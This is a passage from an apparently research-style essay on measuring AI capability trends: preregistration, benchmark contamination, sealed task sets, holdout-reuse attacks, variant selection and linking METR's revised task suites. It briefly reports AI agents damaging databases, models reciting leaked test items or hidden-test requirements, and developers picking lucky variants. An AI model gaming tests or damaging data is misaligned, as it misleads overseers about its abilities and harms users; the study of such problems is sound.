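
Zhu chose the end date after seeing some of the data. August 2026 is the only month with prices from a live download instead of archived web pages, and the download brought in 462 models that appear in no other month. Zhu therefore ended the headline period in July. This was sensible, but a plan that required the same type of source for every month could have made the decision unnecessary. The result also depends on the period chosen. Half of the total change in the index came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall at all from January to July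 2026.

Zhu also varied the treatment of errors in the capability score and the set of anchors, the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. All six combinations showed a fall, ranging from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, and four of the six intervals excluded zero. The direction was more consistent across these choices than across window lengths, but the largest estimate was 2.6 times the smallest.

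Zhu had planned to test whether each of the ten anchors behaved differently for models that came out after it, which could mean that developers had trained on its questions. This registered check was largely impossible because seven of the anchors were older than nearly every model in the data, leaving too few earlier models for comparison. A second registered test covered nine anchors and flagged six. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it lowered the estimated rate of price decline by 0.40 under one treatment of error and 0.51 under another. Under the treatment that Zhu had specified in advance, the change was 0.17 and its interval included zero. Without the second test, the agreement on rankings would have suggested that the trend was stable too.

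### How plans held up once the work began

A threshold fixed in advance matters most when a result falls just short of it, because the result could otherwise be reported as a pass. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard of 421 model configurations to see whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that other benchmarks do not. One of the four hypotheses was that adjusting for release date would reduce the share of variation explained by a single general factor by at least 15 percentage points. The reduction was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the test as failed.

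The same plan did not name the prediction method for its fourth hypothesis, which was that several factors would predict scores on the professional benchmarks better than one general index would. Linear methods supported the hypothesis, and methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. Zhu used the linear method with the lowest error for the main result and published the others in an appendix. This was good disclosure, but Zhu still chose the method after the data were in. Freezing the code in advance would have settled the choice.

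Khurdi measured how often AI agents damage databases and specified in advance when each claim would have to be downgraded. When a development model damaged the database in only some runs of a task, a single run missed the danger 80% of the time. The plan required at least eight such model-task pairs among the held-out models to confirm this figure. There were only five, with an average miss rate of 57.5%, so Khurdi reported the result as underpowered. Another downgrade rule removed a finding that Khurdi had initially favoured.

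Khurdi also left out favorable evidence because of the plan. It required one claim to hold on at least two held-out models, and the claim held on exactly two. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, but Khurdi did not count it because the plan had classed the most capable models as exploratory. A plan for measuring capability trends could set similar minimums, such as how many new systems are needed before anyone announces that growth has changed.

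Deviations were more extensive where the measuring software was new. To test whether five safety benchmarks measure what they should, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, planned to alter the questions and check whether the scores changed only when they should. They registered the plan on 19 April 2026, amended it three days later, and list seven deviations. They dropped one of three models and cut a planned check by human readers. Cutting the check triggered a fallback in the plan, which required them to rename their main measure and withdraw the claims that depended on the check.

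More seriously, they discovered two scoring faults after registering. In one, the software always listed the correct answers first, which gave one model a perfect 1.000. They introduced the other while fixing an earlier fault. The program looked for the model's answer among the 50 most likely next words, often did not find it, and defaulted to the most common answer. The resulting scores looked plausible, and the team noticed the problem only when they inspected the underlying probabilities. Fixing all the faults changed the verdict for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

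Li and colleagues labelled everything after these discoveries exploratory. None of the ten combinations ended up as confirmatory, partly because of the faults and partly because the plan's standard required two checks that the team had not yet implemented. The case still shows the risk of registering a scoring program before testing it thoroughly. Freezing METR's suite early is less risky than freezing a new audit was, because the suite has long been in use, but the regularization error persisted through that use.

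A team can also keep a plan formally in force by amending it continually. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, logged 147 timestamped amendments. They studied how rankings change when the models' answers stay the same and only the scoring conditions differ. In one comparison, a system led another by 0.031 under the original answer key but effectively tied with it under a corrected one, trailing by 0.005.

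After freezing their plan, Lu and colleagues designed a way to report reversals as ties, and they chose its margin of equivalence later still. The method caught all 14 reversals in the data they had declared for it, but only 73% on held-out data and 3 of 13 in a denser set. They label the margin exploratory and keep their failed predictions in the paper, so a reader can separate early choices from late ones, though few will because the log has 147 entries. The drop from 14 of 14 is more persuasive than the log because it shows how much worse a method fitted to known data can do on new data.

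Researchers can follow a registered plan and still be left uncertain about the size of an effect. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, registered a study of how far the AI models tested in academic papers lag behind the best ones available at the time of testing. They started from 112,303 publication records and measured the lag in points on Epoch AI's capability index. The data supported two of their three registered confirmatory hypotheses. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best, and the gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

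Most papers do not state when the tests took place, so the dates behind these figures are largely estimates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. The gap was in the same direction, which is what the registered hypothesis concerned. But the two estimates of its size are very different, and papers that report their dates may also differ from the rest in other ways.

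### What outsiders can check

All of these commitments depend on whether readers can see what the researchers fixed and when. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) makes this visible through its software. The study asks models to work out the rules of unfamiliar worlds, such as one in which force is proportional to speed. Its pass criteria are written in ordinary language, which a researcher can easily reword after an inconvenient result.

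For each world, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, criteria and judging scripts into one file before running any tests. The file carries its own SHA-256 hash, and a version-control tag marks when it was frozen. Whenever anyone saves a change to the project, a program recalculates the hash and blocks the change if it does not match. If a criterion proves faulty, the rules require a new version with its own hash and a note of the deviation in the results. The testing program also stops if a company's server returns a different model version from the one Zhang specified. In the hardest world, none of the 15 attempts passed, a result that might tempt a researcher to relax the criteria.

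This lock works well against accidental and silent edits, but less well against a dishonest owner, who could replace both the file and the stored hash and rewrite the project's history before publishing it. Filing the hash with an outside register on the day of the freeze would make such a replacement detectable.

Locking a plan in advance does not fix its flaws, so registered reports add outside review. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried this in its 2020 and 2021 workshops on preregistration. Reviewers judged proposals before researchers ran the experiments, and papers with the results appeared later in the workshops' proceedings.

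More recent proposals focus on reporting. Reuel and colleagues based their Evaluation Cards framework on a preregistered review of 52 papers on how to evaluate AI. The framework covers every stage of an evaluation, and its items for the stage before the first run include preregistration of the design, the protocol, the scoring rules, the held-out data and any pilot tests. The working platform, however, collects only information likely to appear in published documents, and leaves commitments made before a run to preregistration registers. This limits the work for evaluators, since the platform can fill in most fields automatically.

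As a result, the platform measures how fully people report evaluations, not how often they commit to a method beforehand or keep to it. The median benchmark has documentation for 10.7% of the fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a result, so nobody can compare it with a second measurement. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases. The evidence on whether evaluators commit to a method and keep to it comes from teams that chose both to register and to publish their deviations, and they are probably more careful than most.

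## What does a sealed task set protect against?

Zhang's lock fixed the questions and the pass criteria, but a fixed question is a fair test only if it is new to the model. Sealing the tasks protects against developers training on them, whether deliberately or because the tasks were in data collected from the web, and against developers tuning their systems towards them. It doesn't protect against a measuring group choosing tasks that favour a fast or a slow trend, because sealing a biased selection keeps the bias and makes it harder for outsiders to notice.

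Task exposure, like an analysis choice, changes the estimated doubling time only if it affects newer systems more or less than older ones. So for a trend, it matters most whether exposure is getting worse.

### How much exposure changes scores

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents evidence that benchmark questions are leaking into AI models' training data at an accelerating rate. In one part of the study, the researchers tested base models, which developers have trained on large amounts of text but not yet turned into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions of the same test in order, with their answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

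A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, word for word. In HumanEval, an old set of programming problems, 96% of questions counted as leaked for the Baidu model, compared with 9% for a base model from DeepSeek. Baidu's model had the highest average of four models across 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. With every leaked question marked wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four, while the other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. But the rule also misses questions that a model has seen but cannot recite.

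Released models show similar signs. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, hides its scoring tests from the agent while the agent works. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stated requirements that appear only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. In another probe, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach and included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions mention no ranges. A well-read model might guess vocal ranges, but guessing is a poor explanation for an earlier finding by Schaeffer and Räuker, whose work the study replicates. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept applying the old rule.

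Models can also remember answers to public coding tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about tasks in that benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

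These findings show that models have seen test material, but not how much it raised their scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect directly by training copies of a small open model on different data. A copy trained on 15,000 clean examples scored 42.5% on average, and one trained on about 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks scored 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 61.2%. So a few thousand leaked examples produced more than half the improvement that 1.2 million clean ones did.

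Writing new tasks helps only while the tasks stay private. Epoch AI reports that the tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, were written from scratch to limit contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares scores on 89 of these tasks with scores on MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the same tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are about as large as those on GSM1k, a 2024 test modeled on an existing school mathematics test. However, the changed tasks may simply be harder, and the comparison lacks a model that is certain to have had no training on the originals.

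### Exposure that sealing cannot prevent

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) sorts leaks by whether holding out the benchmark would have stopped them. Holding it out would stop a web crawler from collecting the test. It would not help if the test draws on public material that models have already read, as happens with forecasting questions and old software bugs. Nor would it help if the tasks are new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that a model can skip the reasoning the test is meant to require.

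Mathematics offers clear examples because authors take care to keep the problems unpublished. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a research-level problem in it that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed.

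Whether using the preprint counts as contamination depends on what a group wants to measure. A group measuring whether AI can get the work done should count the solution, since a mathematician would also use the preprint, but a group measuring original reasoning should not. METR's time horizon is closer to the first case because its software tasks resemble jobs that people do with the usual references.

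### Private and semi-private sets

The simplest design is a permanent private task set. The ARC Prize Foundation uses one for its puzzle competition. Entrants upload code to Kaggle, a contest platform, which runs it on the hidden tasks and returns a score. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries that year. Kaggle used 120 semi-private tasks for scores during the contest and a separate 120 private tasks for the final result.

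*Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems keep learning new puzzle rules, uses the same design and also checks for accidental overlap. Its creators wrote a solving program for each candidate private rule and ran it on all 1,920 public tasks from the first two ARC benchmarks. They dropped the six rules whose programs solved at least one public task, then froze the set. This check takes little work for puzzles with exact answers, but for METR's long software tasks, somebody would have to judge whether two projects are too similar.

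Companies do not upload their flagship models to contest platforms, so a group that wants to measure those models has to send its tasks to the companies' servers. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its semi-private set for this purpose, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge some risk of leakage. A company can promise not to store the tasks, but outsiders cannot check. The foundation never shares the answers, but a company that kept the tasks could solve them.

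METR has the same problem whenever it tests a closed model. If METR sealed a task set in January 2027, the tasks would be new to the first system it tested, but by the tenth, each large company might have had the whole set on its servers more than once. The risk of misuse therefore grows over the life of a trend, and misuse would make progress look faster than it was.

Groups often look for leakage by comparing scores on public and hidden tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle solver that its developers tuned on the 120 public evaluation tasks. It scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set, which the paper takes as a sign of limited overfitting. With sets this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large over half the time, so the comparison could have missed several percentage points of overfitting.

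According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's public environments only demonstrate the format and leave out many mechanics of the private ones. This gives developers less to tune towards, but it also means that a gap between public and private scores can't be used to detect leakage.

### A holdout inside a funded benchmark

FrontierMath has a more complicated arrangement because an AI company paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but about 50. Epoch may test any company's models on them, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems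 had not known who was paying.

The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the holdout was not really a holdout because OpenAI would see the problem statements. He had expected a test on problems that nobody at the company had seen. His objection is fair because a company that has the statements can pay a mathematician for solutions or train its models on similar problems. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, and kept 20 of its problems entirely to itself.

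| FrontierMath problems | What OpenAI has | GPT-5.2 Pro solved | GPT-5.4 Pro solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, 237 problems | Statements and solutions | not reported here | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, 53 problems | Statements only | not reported here | 42% |
| Tier 4, 28 problems | Statements and solutions | 18% | 25% |
| Tier 4, 20 problems | Nothing | 50% | 55% |

GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both did much better on the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen than on those it had. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems OpenAI had seen, but Epoch found neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap statistically significant.

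The Tier 4 result makes large-scale cheating unlikely. But it also suggests that the 20 withheld problems are easier for AI systems than the other 28, which could hide a modest benefit from exposure. A better check would compare the gap between OpenAI's scores on the two groups with the same gap for Anthropic's or Google's models. Those companies never had access, so their gap would show the difference in difficulty.

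### Tasks that do not exist yet

A test can also use questions whose answers are still unpublished when the systems are finalised. CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, has worked this way every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have measured a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence before publishing the shape. Teams submit predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. AlphaFold's success there in 2020 convinced biologists quickly, partly because no team could have trained on the answers.

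CASP also limits the organisers' influence, since they depend on whatever proteins laboratories are studying. But this means difficulty changes from one round to the next.

The K Prize applied the idea to software. Teams had to submit their systems by March 2025. The organisers then built the test from problems that users reported after that date on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The winning entry solved 7.5% of them, when leading systems were scoring around 75% on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the K Prize ran entries offline with limited computing power, which ruled out the flagship models.

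First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians, is close to a sealed exam. It uses research problems whose authors have solved them but not published the solutions. For the first batch in February 2026, described in *First Proof* (2026), the organisers posted ten questions with encrypted answers and let anyone try them. They did not verify that the AI systems had worked alone, and they did not consider the questions a benchmark.

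The second batch was much stricter (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Authors could not discuss their problems with any AI system unless the provider had agreed to keep no data, and could not work for AI companies during the project. Companies and academic teams could enter only systems built on models that were already public on 28 May. The organisers ran four systems on their own cloud machines, with 24 hours to solve all ten problems and no human help. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On 10 June the organisers published the problems, the solutions, the referees' reports and the logs.

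At least one system solved seven of the ten problems to the referees' satisfaction. Although the second problem had stayed secret, three systems solved it, all by adapting a proof that its author had already published for a similar question.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a similar exam for language models in general. Tasks would come from an open call to people who may not enter a model. A committee would select and lock the tasks and publish a hash of the encrypted file. Developers would then submit a frozen model, or commit to a fixed version on their own servers, without knowing even the types of task. The organisers would run every entry with the same software and a fixed rule for retries. Within about a month of the results, they would release the tasks and code so that outsiders could check them.

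Cruz and Aji had not run a pilot when they made the proposal in March 2026. They acknowledge that a company can change what runs on its servers without telling anyone, so they would report results for company-hosted models separately from those for models that the organisers ran themselves. They also warn that a small exam can reward whichever skills the committee happened to include, and their suggested pilot has only five to ten kinds of task.

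Epoch AI avoids leaked answers by using a set of unsolved problems. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch removes each problem once an AI system or a person solves it, so it reports no percentage scores. The set can show that AI has done something new, but it cannot give a rate of progress without a score on a fixed set of problems.

### Picking the best of many tries

A developer can gain from a secret test without seeing any of its tasks if it can get scores for many versions of its model. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study that Cruz and Aji cite, found that companies had tested up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, before choosing one to make public.

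Suppose 27 variants each have a 50% chance of passing each of 228 independent tasks. The standard deviation of a variant's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 228), or 3.3 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring variant therefore scores about 56.6% on average, and the extra 6.6 points are luck.

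A gain in score also lengthens the time horizon. If the tasks were spread evenly over a 10,000-fold range of lengths, roughly the range of METR's suite, each percentage point would multiply the horizon by 10,000^0.01, or about 1.10, and 6.6 points would multiply it by 1.8. With six independent runs per task, as in METR's procedure, the gain would shrink to 2.7 points and the factor to about 1.3. Variants of one model also tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so luck would add even less.

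Selecting the best variant would change the measured doubling time only if developers tried more variants over the years. The best of three variants scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With one run per task, going from three variants to 27 adds an average of 3.8 points to the best score, which multiplies the measured horizon by 1.4. If that increase happened during a year in which true horizons doubled every four months, the measured doubling time would be 3.4 months.

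If METR scored several candidate models from one developer, the developer could pick the one that scored highest partly by luck. METR can prevent this by testing only each developer's public flagship, once. The developer can still compare variants on its own tests, but the luck that helped the winner there does not carry over to METR's tasks.

### How a holdout wears out

Repeated scoring leaks information about a secret test even if each entry is different. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a simple attack in 2015. An attacker submits 100 sheets of random answers to a secret test of 100 yes-or-no questions. The attacker keeps the sheets that happen to score above 50%, reverses every answer on those that score below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote of the sheets. The result will score about 79% on the secret test without any knowledge of the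 subject, and 50% on new questions.

The attack does not work directly on METR's tasks, because random output almost never completes a software project. But a developer does the same thing more slowly if it keeps every adjustment that raises its score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which draws lessons from machine learning contests, cites the ARC Prize organisers' estimate that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If those scores had come from 10,000 independent entries, each with a true success rate of 50%, the best would have scored about 69% by luck. The real entries were far from independent, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but it shows why the organisers were worried.

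Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organiser tells a team its new score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, such as three points, and otherwise repeats the old score. Small lucky gains then look the same as failures, so a team cannot build on them. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the published best score stays below a constant times (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k entries on n questions. For 27 entries and 228 tasks the expression equals 0.34, about a third of the whole scale, so the guarantee is no use to METR. The method suits contests with many thousands of questions, although in practice its errors can be much smaller than the worst case.

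Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in the same year. The organiser has a public set and a secret set of the same kind. When a researcher asks for a score, a program computes it on both. If the two scores are close, the program returns the public one, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the secret set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the secret score with a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Honest researchers rarely use up the budget, so the organiser can use the secret set to check a very large number of scores.

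This requires public tasks that resemble the secret ones. ARC-AGI-3's public tasks differ from its secret ones by design, and METR's public tasks include the five machine learning problems that account for most of the difference between Opus 4.6's public and private results. METR also needs either remedy less, because it measures only a few dozen systems and publishes one result for each. Its tasks are more likely to leak through company servers than through scores.

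### Who chooses the tasks

None of these protections constrains the group that writes the tasks, and even a sensible procedure for choosing them can still shape the result. Before the second batch of First Proof, for example, Abouzaid and colleagues had each author try the candidate problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. They wanted to remove problems that a standard method or a known result would solve, and they discarded two. The models had solved none of the ten that remained.

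Screening problems against the latest models is reasonable for a test of what the best systems can add, but it would be a serious flaw in a measure of trends. If the organisers screened each batch this way, the latest models would start near zero on each one, and the scores would show little growth even if AI improved quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third batch, released on 14 October 2026, five systems passed nine, seven, four, three and none of the ten problems. It advises against pooling the batches because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

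A measuring group can limit its influence over the tasks in two ways. It can have outsiders write them, as First Proof does, provided the outsiders have no stake in the answer. First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is one reason its rules on authors' employment matter. The group can also select tasks by a rule fixed in advance. For example, METR could collect 400 finished tasks, publish a hash of the list, and use the numbers from a later public lottery to draw 150 of them. Nobody at METR could then favour a kind of task that recent systems do well on, except by putting more of that kind into the pool.

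The K Prize's approach removes some of that remaining freedom, because a rule such as "every bug report filed in these 50 projects in June that has a merged fix by September" leaves the organisers little to choose. METR would have to adapt this approach, because people would have to be timed on the tasks after the systems were frozen, and the fixes would be public by the time of the test.

### Broken tasks behind the seal

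The main objection to secret tasks is that they hide mistakes. Mathematicians had peer-reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, and a second review of a random sample, arranged by Epoch AI, found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had reached 42% by 12 June, when Epoch released a corrected version. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, out of 350.

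Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar after the correction, while scores rose across the board. The errors therefore mattered little to anyone who only wanted to know which model was best. They distort trends more, because a wrong answer key marks every correct solution wrong. If a third of the problems have this error, even a perfect system scores only 67%, and progress seems to slow as systems approach that ceiling. Plotting corrected scores on the same line as old ones would then make progress appear to accelerate suddenly.

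Publishing the tasks would not necessarily have exposed the errors sooner. SWE-bench Verified has been public since August 2024, and three engineers had checked each of its 500 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI still found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks it audited, which were tasks its o3 model often failed. That is at least 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked features that weren't in it.

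OpenAI looked because progress on the benchmark had stalled. Epoch found two faulty problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, and credited several models with solutions it had marked wrong. Strong systems expose errors by giving answers that don't match the key. A group with sealed tasks can also find errors this way, but it should review a random sample of passes along with the failures. Reviewing only failures would correct the mistakes that lowered scores and leave those that raised them.

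The usual reply to the objection is to release the tasks later. Cruz and Aji would keep tasks secret during the test, publish them afterwards, and rerun every entry if someone found a scoring bug. First Proof has shown that a group can publish everything within days. Once the tasks are public, though, developers can train on them, so they are no longer useful for later tests. A group that follows a trend for several years could instead release a random fifth of its tasks each year. Outsiders could check those tasks and estimate how many of the others are faulty, while the group kept using the unreleased ones.

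## How can a trend stay comparable when its tasks are replaced?

A group that releases a fifth of its tasks every year will use up the original set in five years, so it needs new tasks to keep measuring. It also needs harder ones, because systems outgrow any fixed suite. But a trend compares systems from different years, so they must all be measured on the same scale. If the tasks change while the systems improve, some of the measured growth may come from the change in tasks.

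### Three suites in twenty months

METR's first suite, published in March 2025, had only 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. By November that was too few to measure Claude Opus 4.5 precisely. The model's estimated time horizon was 289 minutes, with an upper limit 4.4 times as high.

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026. It kept 155 of the old tasks, 102 of them unaltered, and added 73 that had since passed its quality checks. This gave the suite 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the estimate. But according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new suite was already "nearly saturated". On 8 May, 99 days after the release, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

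The next update came on 20 November. At one doubling every four months, the horizons of leading systems would have tripled between the warning and the update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. METR had announced in January that it was working on longer tasks, but it did not explain how it would join the new results to the old ones, either in that announcement or on its page of current estimates as of 2 September.

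The method of joining the old and new task suites could account for an apparent change of pace. The Information's figure for November is about 110 days, and METR's January figure for systems since 2023 was 131. If the new suite stretched differences between systems by a fifth, that alone would reduce 131 days to about 110. The two figures may also cover different periods, since METR's January estimate for systems since 2024 was 89 days.

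### What the January revision did to the trend

METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in January, so it kept their old estimates and fitted a single trend to the old and new estimates, which it calls the "stitched" trend. The 196-day doubling time since 2019 therefore combines results from two task suites.

The stitched trend has almost the same doubling time as the old suite's (196.5 days compared with 195.8), but only because two changes roughly cancel over the whole period. The new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent systems, so the stitched line rises more slowly before GPT-4 and faster after it. METR noted that the stitched points fit a straight line slightly less well.

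| System | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

METR also changed its test software in January, but it ran three models with all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. With the old tasks and software, o3's horizon was 10 times GPT-4o's. The new software alone raised the ratio to 13, the new tasks alone raised it to 19, and both together raised it to about 24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stayed between 56 and 59 minutes in all four combinations. The new tasks widened the gap between o3 and GPT-4o more than the new software did.

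The essay *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant news in the January update. Growth had already sped up on the first task suite, where the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024, and recent growth is also faster on the revised suite. But the drop from 165 to 131 days for systems since 2023 came from the revision itself, because METR had added no newer systems.

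METR noted that the new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval, but called this a weak test. The interval shows how much the estimate might change if all the tasks were replaced, but most were kept.

### Linking two tests

Examination boards have a similar problem. They need new questions every year, but a score of 70 should mean the same thing each time. Statisticians solve this by linking, which puts scores from two tests on one scale.

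One method is to give both tests to the same people and use the difference between their scores to see which test is harder. The other is to include some of the same questions in both tests. Suppose last year's pupils answered 60% of the shared questions correctly and this year's pupils answered 66%, which means this year's group is stronger. If both groups scored 60% on the rest of their papers, this year's other questions must have been harder, and the exam board should adjust for that.

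AI systems make good common test-takers because METR can start a model afresh for each run, whereas a pupil learns from the first test or gets tired. But companies withdraw old models. METR ran o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, using the old software, before those models were withdrawn.

The 102 unaltered tasks could serve as the common questions. Item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian apply to METR's data, estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each task on one scale. A group could hold the difficulty of the shared tasks fixed and estimate the difficulty of the new ones relative to them. But the shared tasks are also the oldest and the most likely to have leaked. If newer systems do well on them from memory, the model will overestimate both the ability of those systems and the difficulty of the new tasks.

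Measuring tasks by human working time does not by itself make suites comparable. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with time. A system therefore improves much less when its horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 than when it grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may help explain why GPT-4's estimates moved so much, since a small change in the measured success rate changes the horizon a lot where difficulty is nearly flat.

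With common test-takers, the simplest link is a straight line:

g(new) = α + β·g(old) + error

Here "old" and "new" are one system's scores on the two suites, and g is the scale on which the group compares them. For time horizons g is usually a logarithm. If β = 1, every horizon changes by the same factor, a pure shift that leaves the doubling time alone. If β is above 1, the new suite spreads the systems further apart. (This β is the slope of the link and has nothing to do with the slope of METR's success curve.)

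On the old suite, the base-2 logarithm of the horizon rises by 1/T each day, where T is the doubling time. On the new one it rises by β/T, so

new doubling time = old doubling time / β

With β = 1.2, a system with twice another's horizon on the old suite has 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. The measured doubling time falls from 165 days to 137.5, even though the systems haven't changed. A second revision with the same slope would shorten it to 115.

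### Costa's estimate

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated β for METR's January revision. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones but found that the available measurements could not support the forecast, and audited the public record instead. The paper is a single-author preprint that no journal has reviewed.

Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, using seven systems that METR had measured on both suites. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. The interval narrowly excludes a slope of 1, which would indicate a pure shift.

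METR's January table also has seven systems with both figures. A least-squares fit to them gives a slope of 1.26, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.45. The difference may come from METR's March correction, since Costa used data as of 12 August. The correction lowered the newest horizons and raised the oldest, which would reduce the slope. The January slope matches METR's trends, since 165 divided by 1.26 is 131.

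The result depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. For the five systems released in 2025, the January figures give a slope of 1.03, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.5. The new suite raised those five by an average of 23%, and the data don't distinguish this from a pure shift. The stretch therefore lies between the 2023 and 2025 systems, and a trend that starts in 2025 may not need correcting for it. The March 2023 GPT-4 is also an awkward reference point if METR ran that version on the old software, because its pair of estimates would then reflect only the change of tasks.

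Costa's method treats the old scores as exact. Random error in them would pull the estimated slope towards zero, so the true slope could be steeper. But the two suites share many tasks, so the same error can appear in both of a system's scores, which pulls the slope towards 1. Costa acknowledges the first problem and would prefer a method that allows for error in both scores.

Seven systems are too few for a precise link. By Costa's calculation, they give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread. About 16 would be enough if half were at each end of the old range, but a group would need some in the middle to check that the link is straight.

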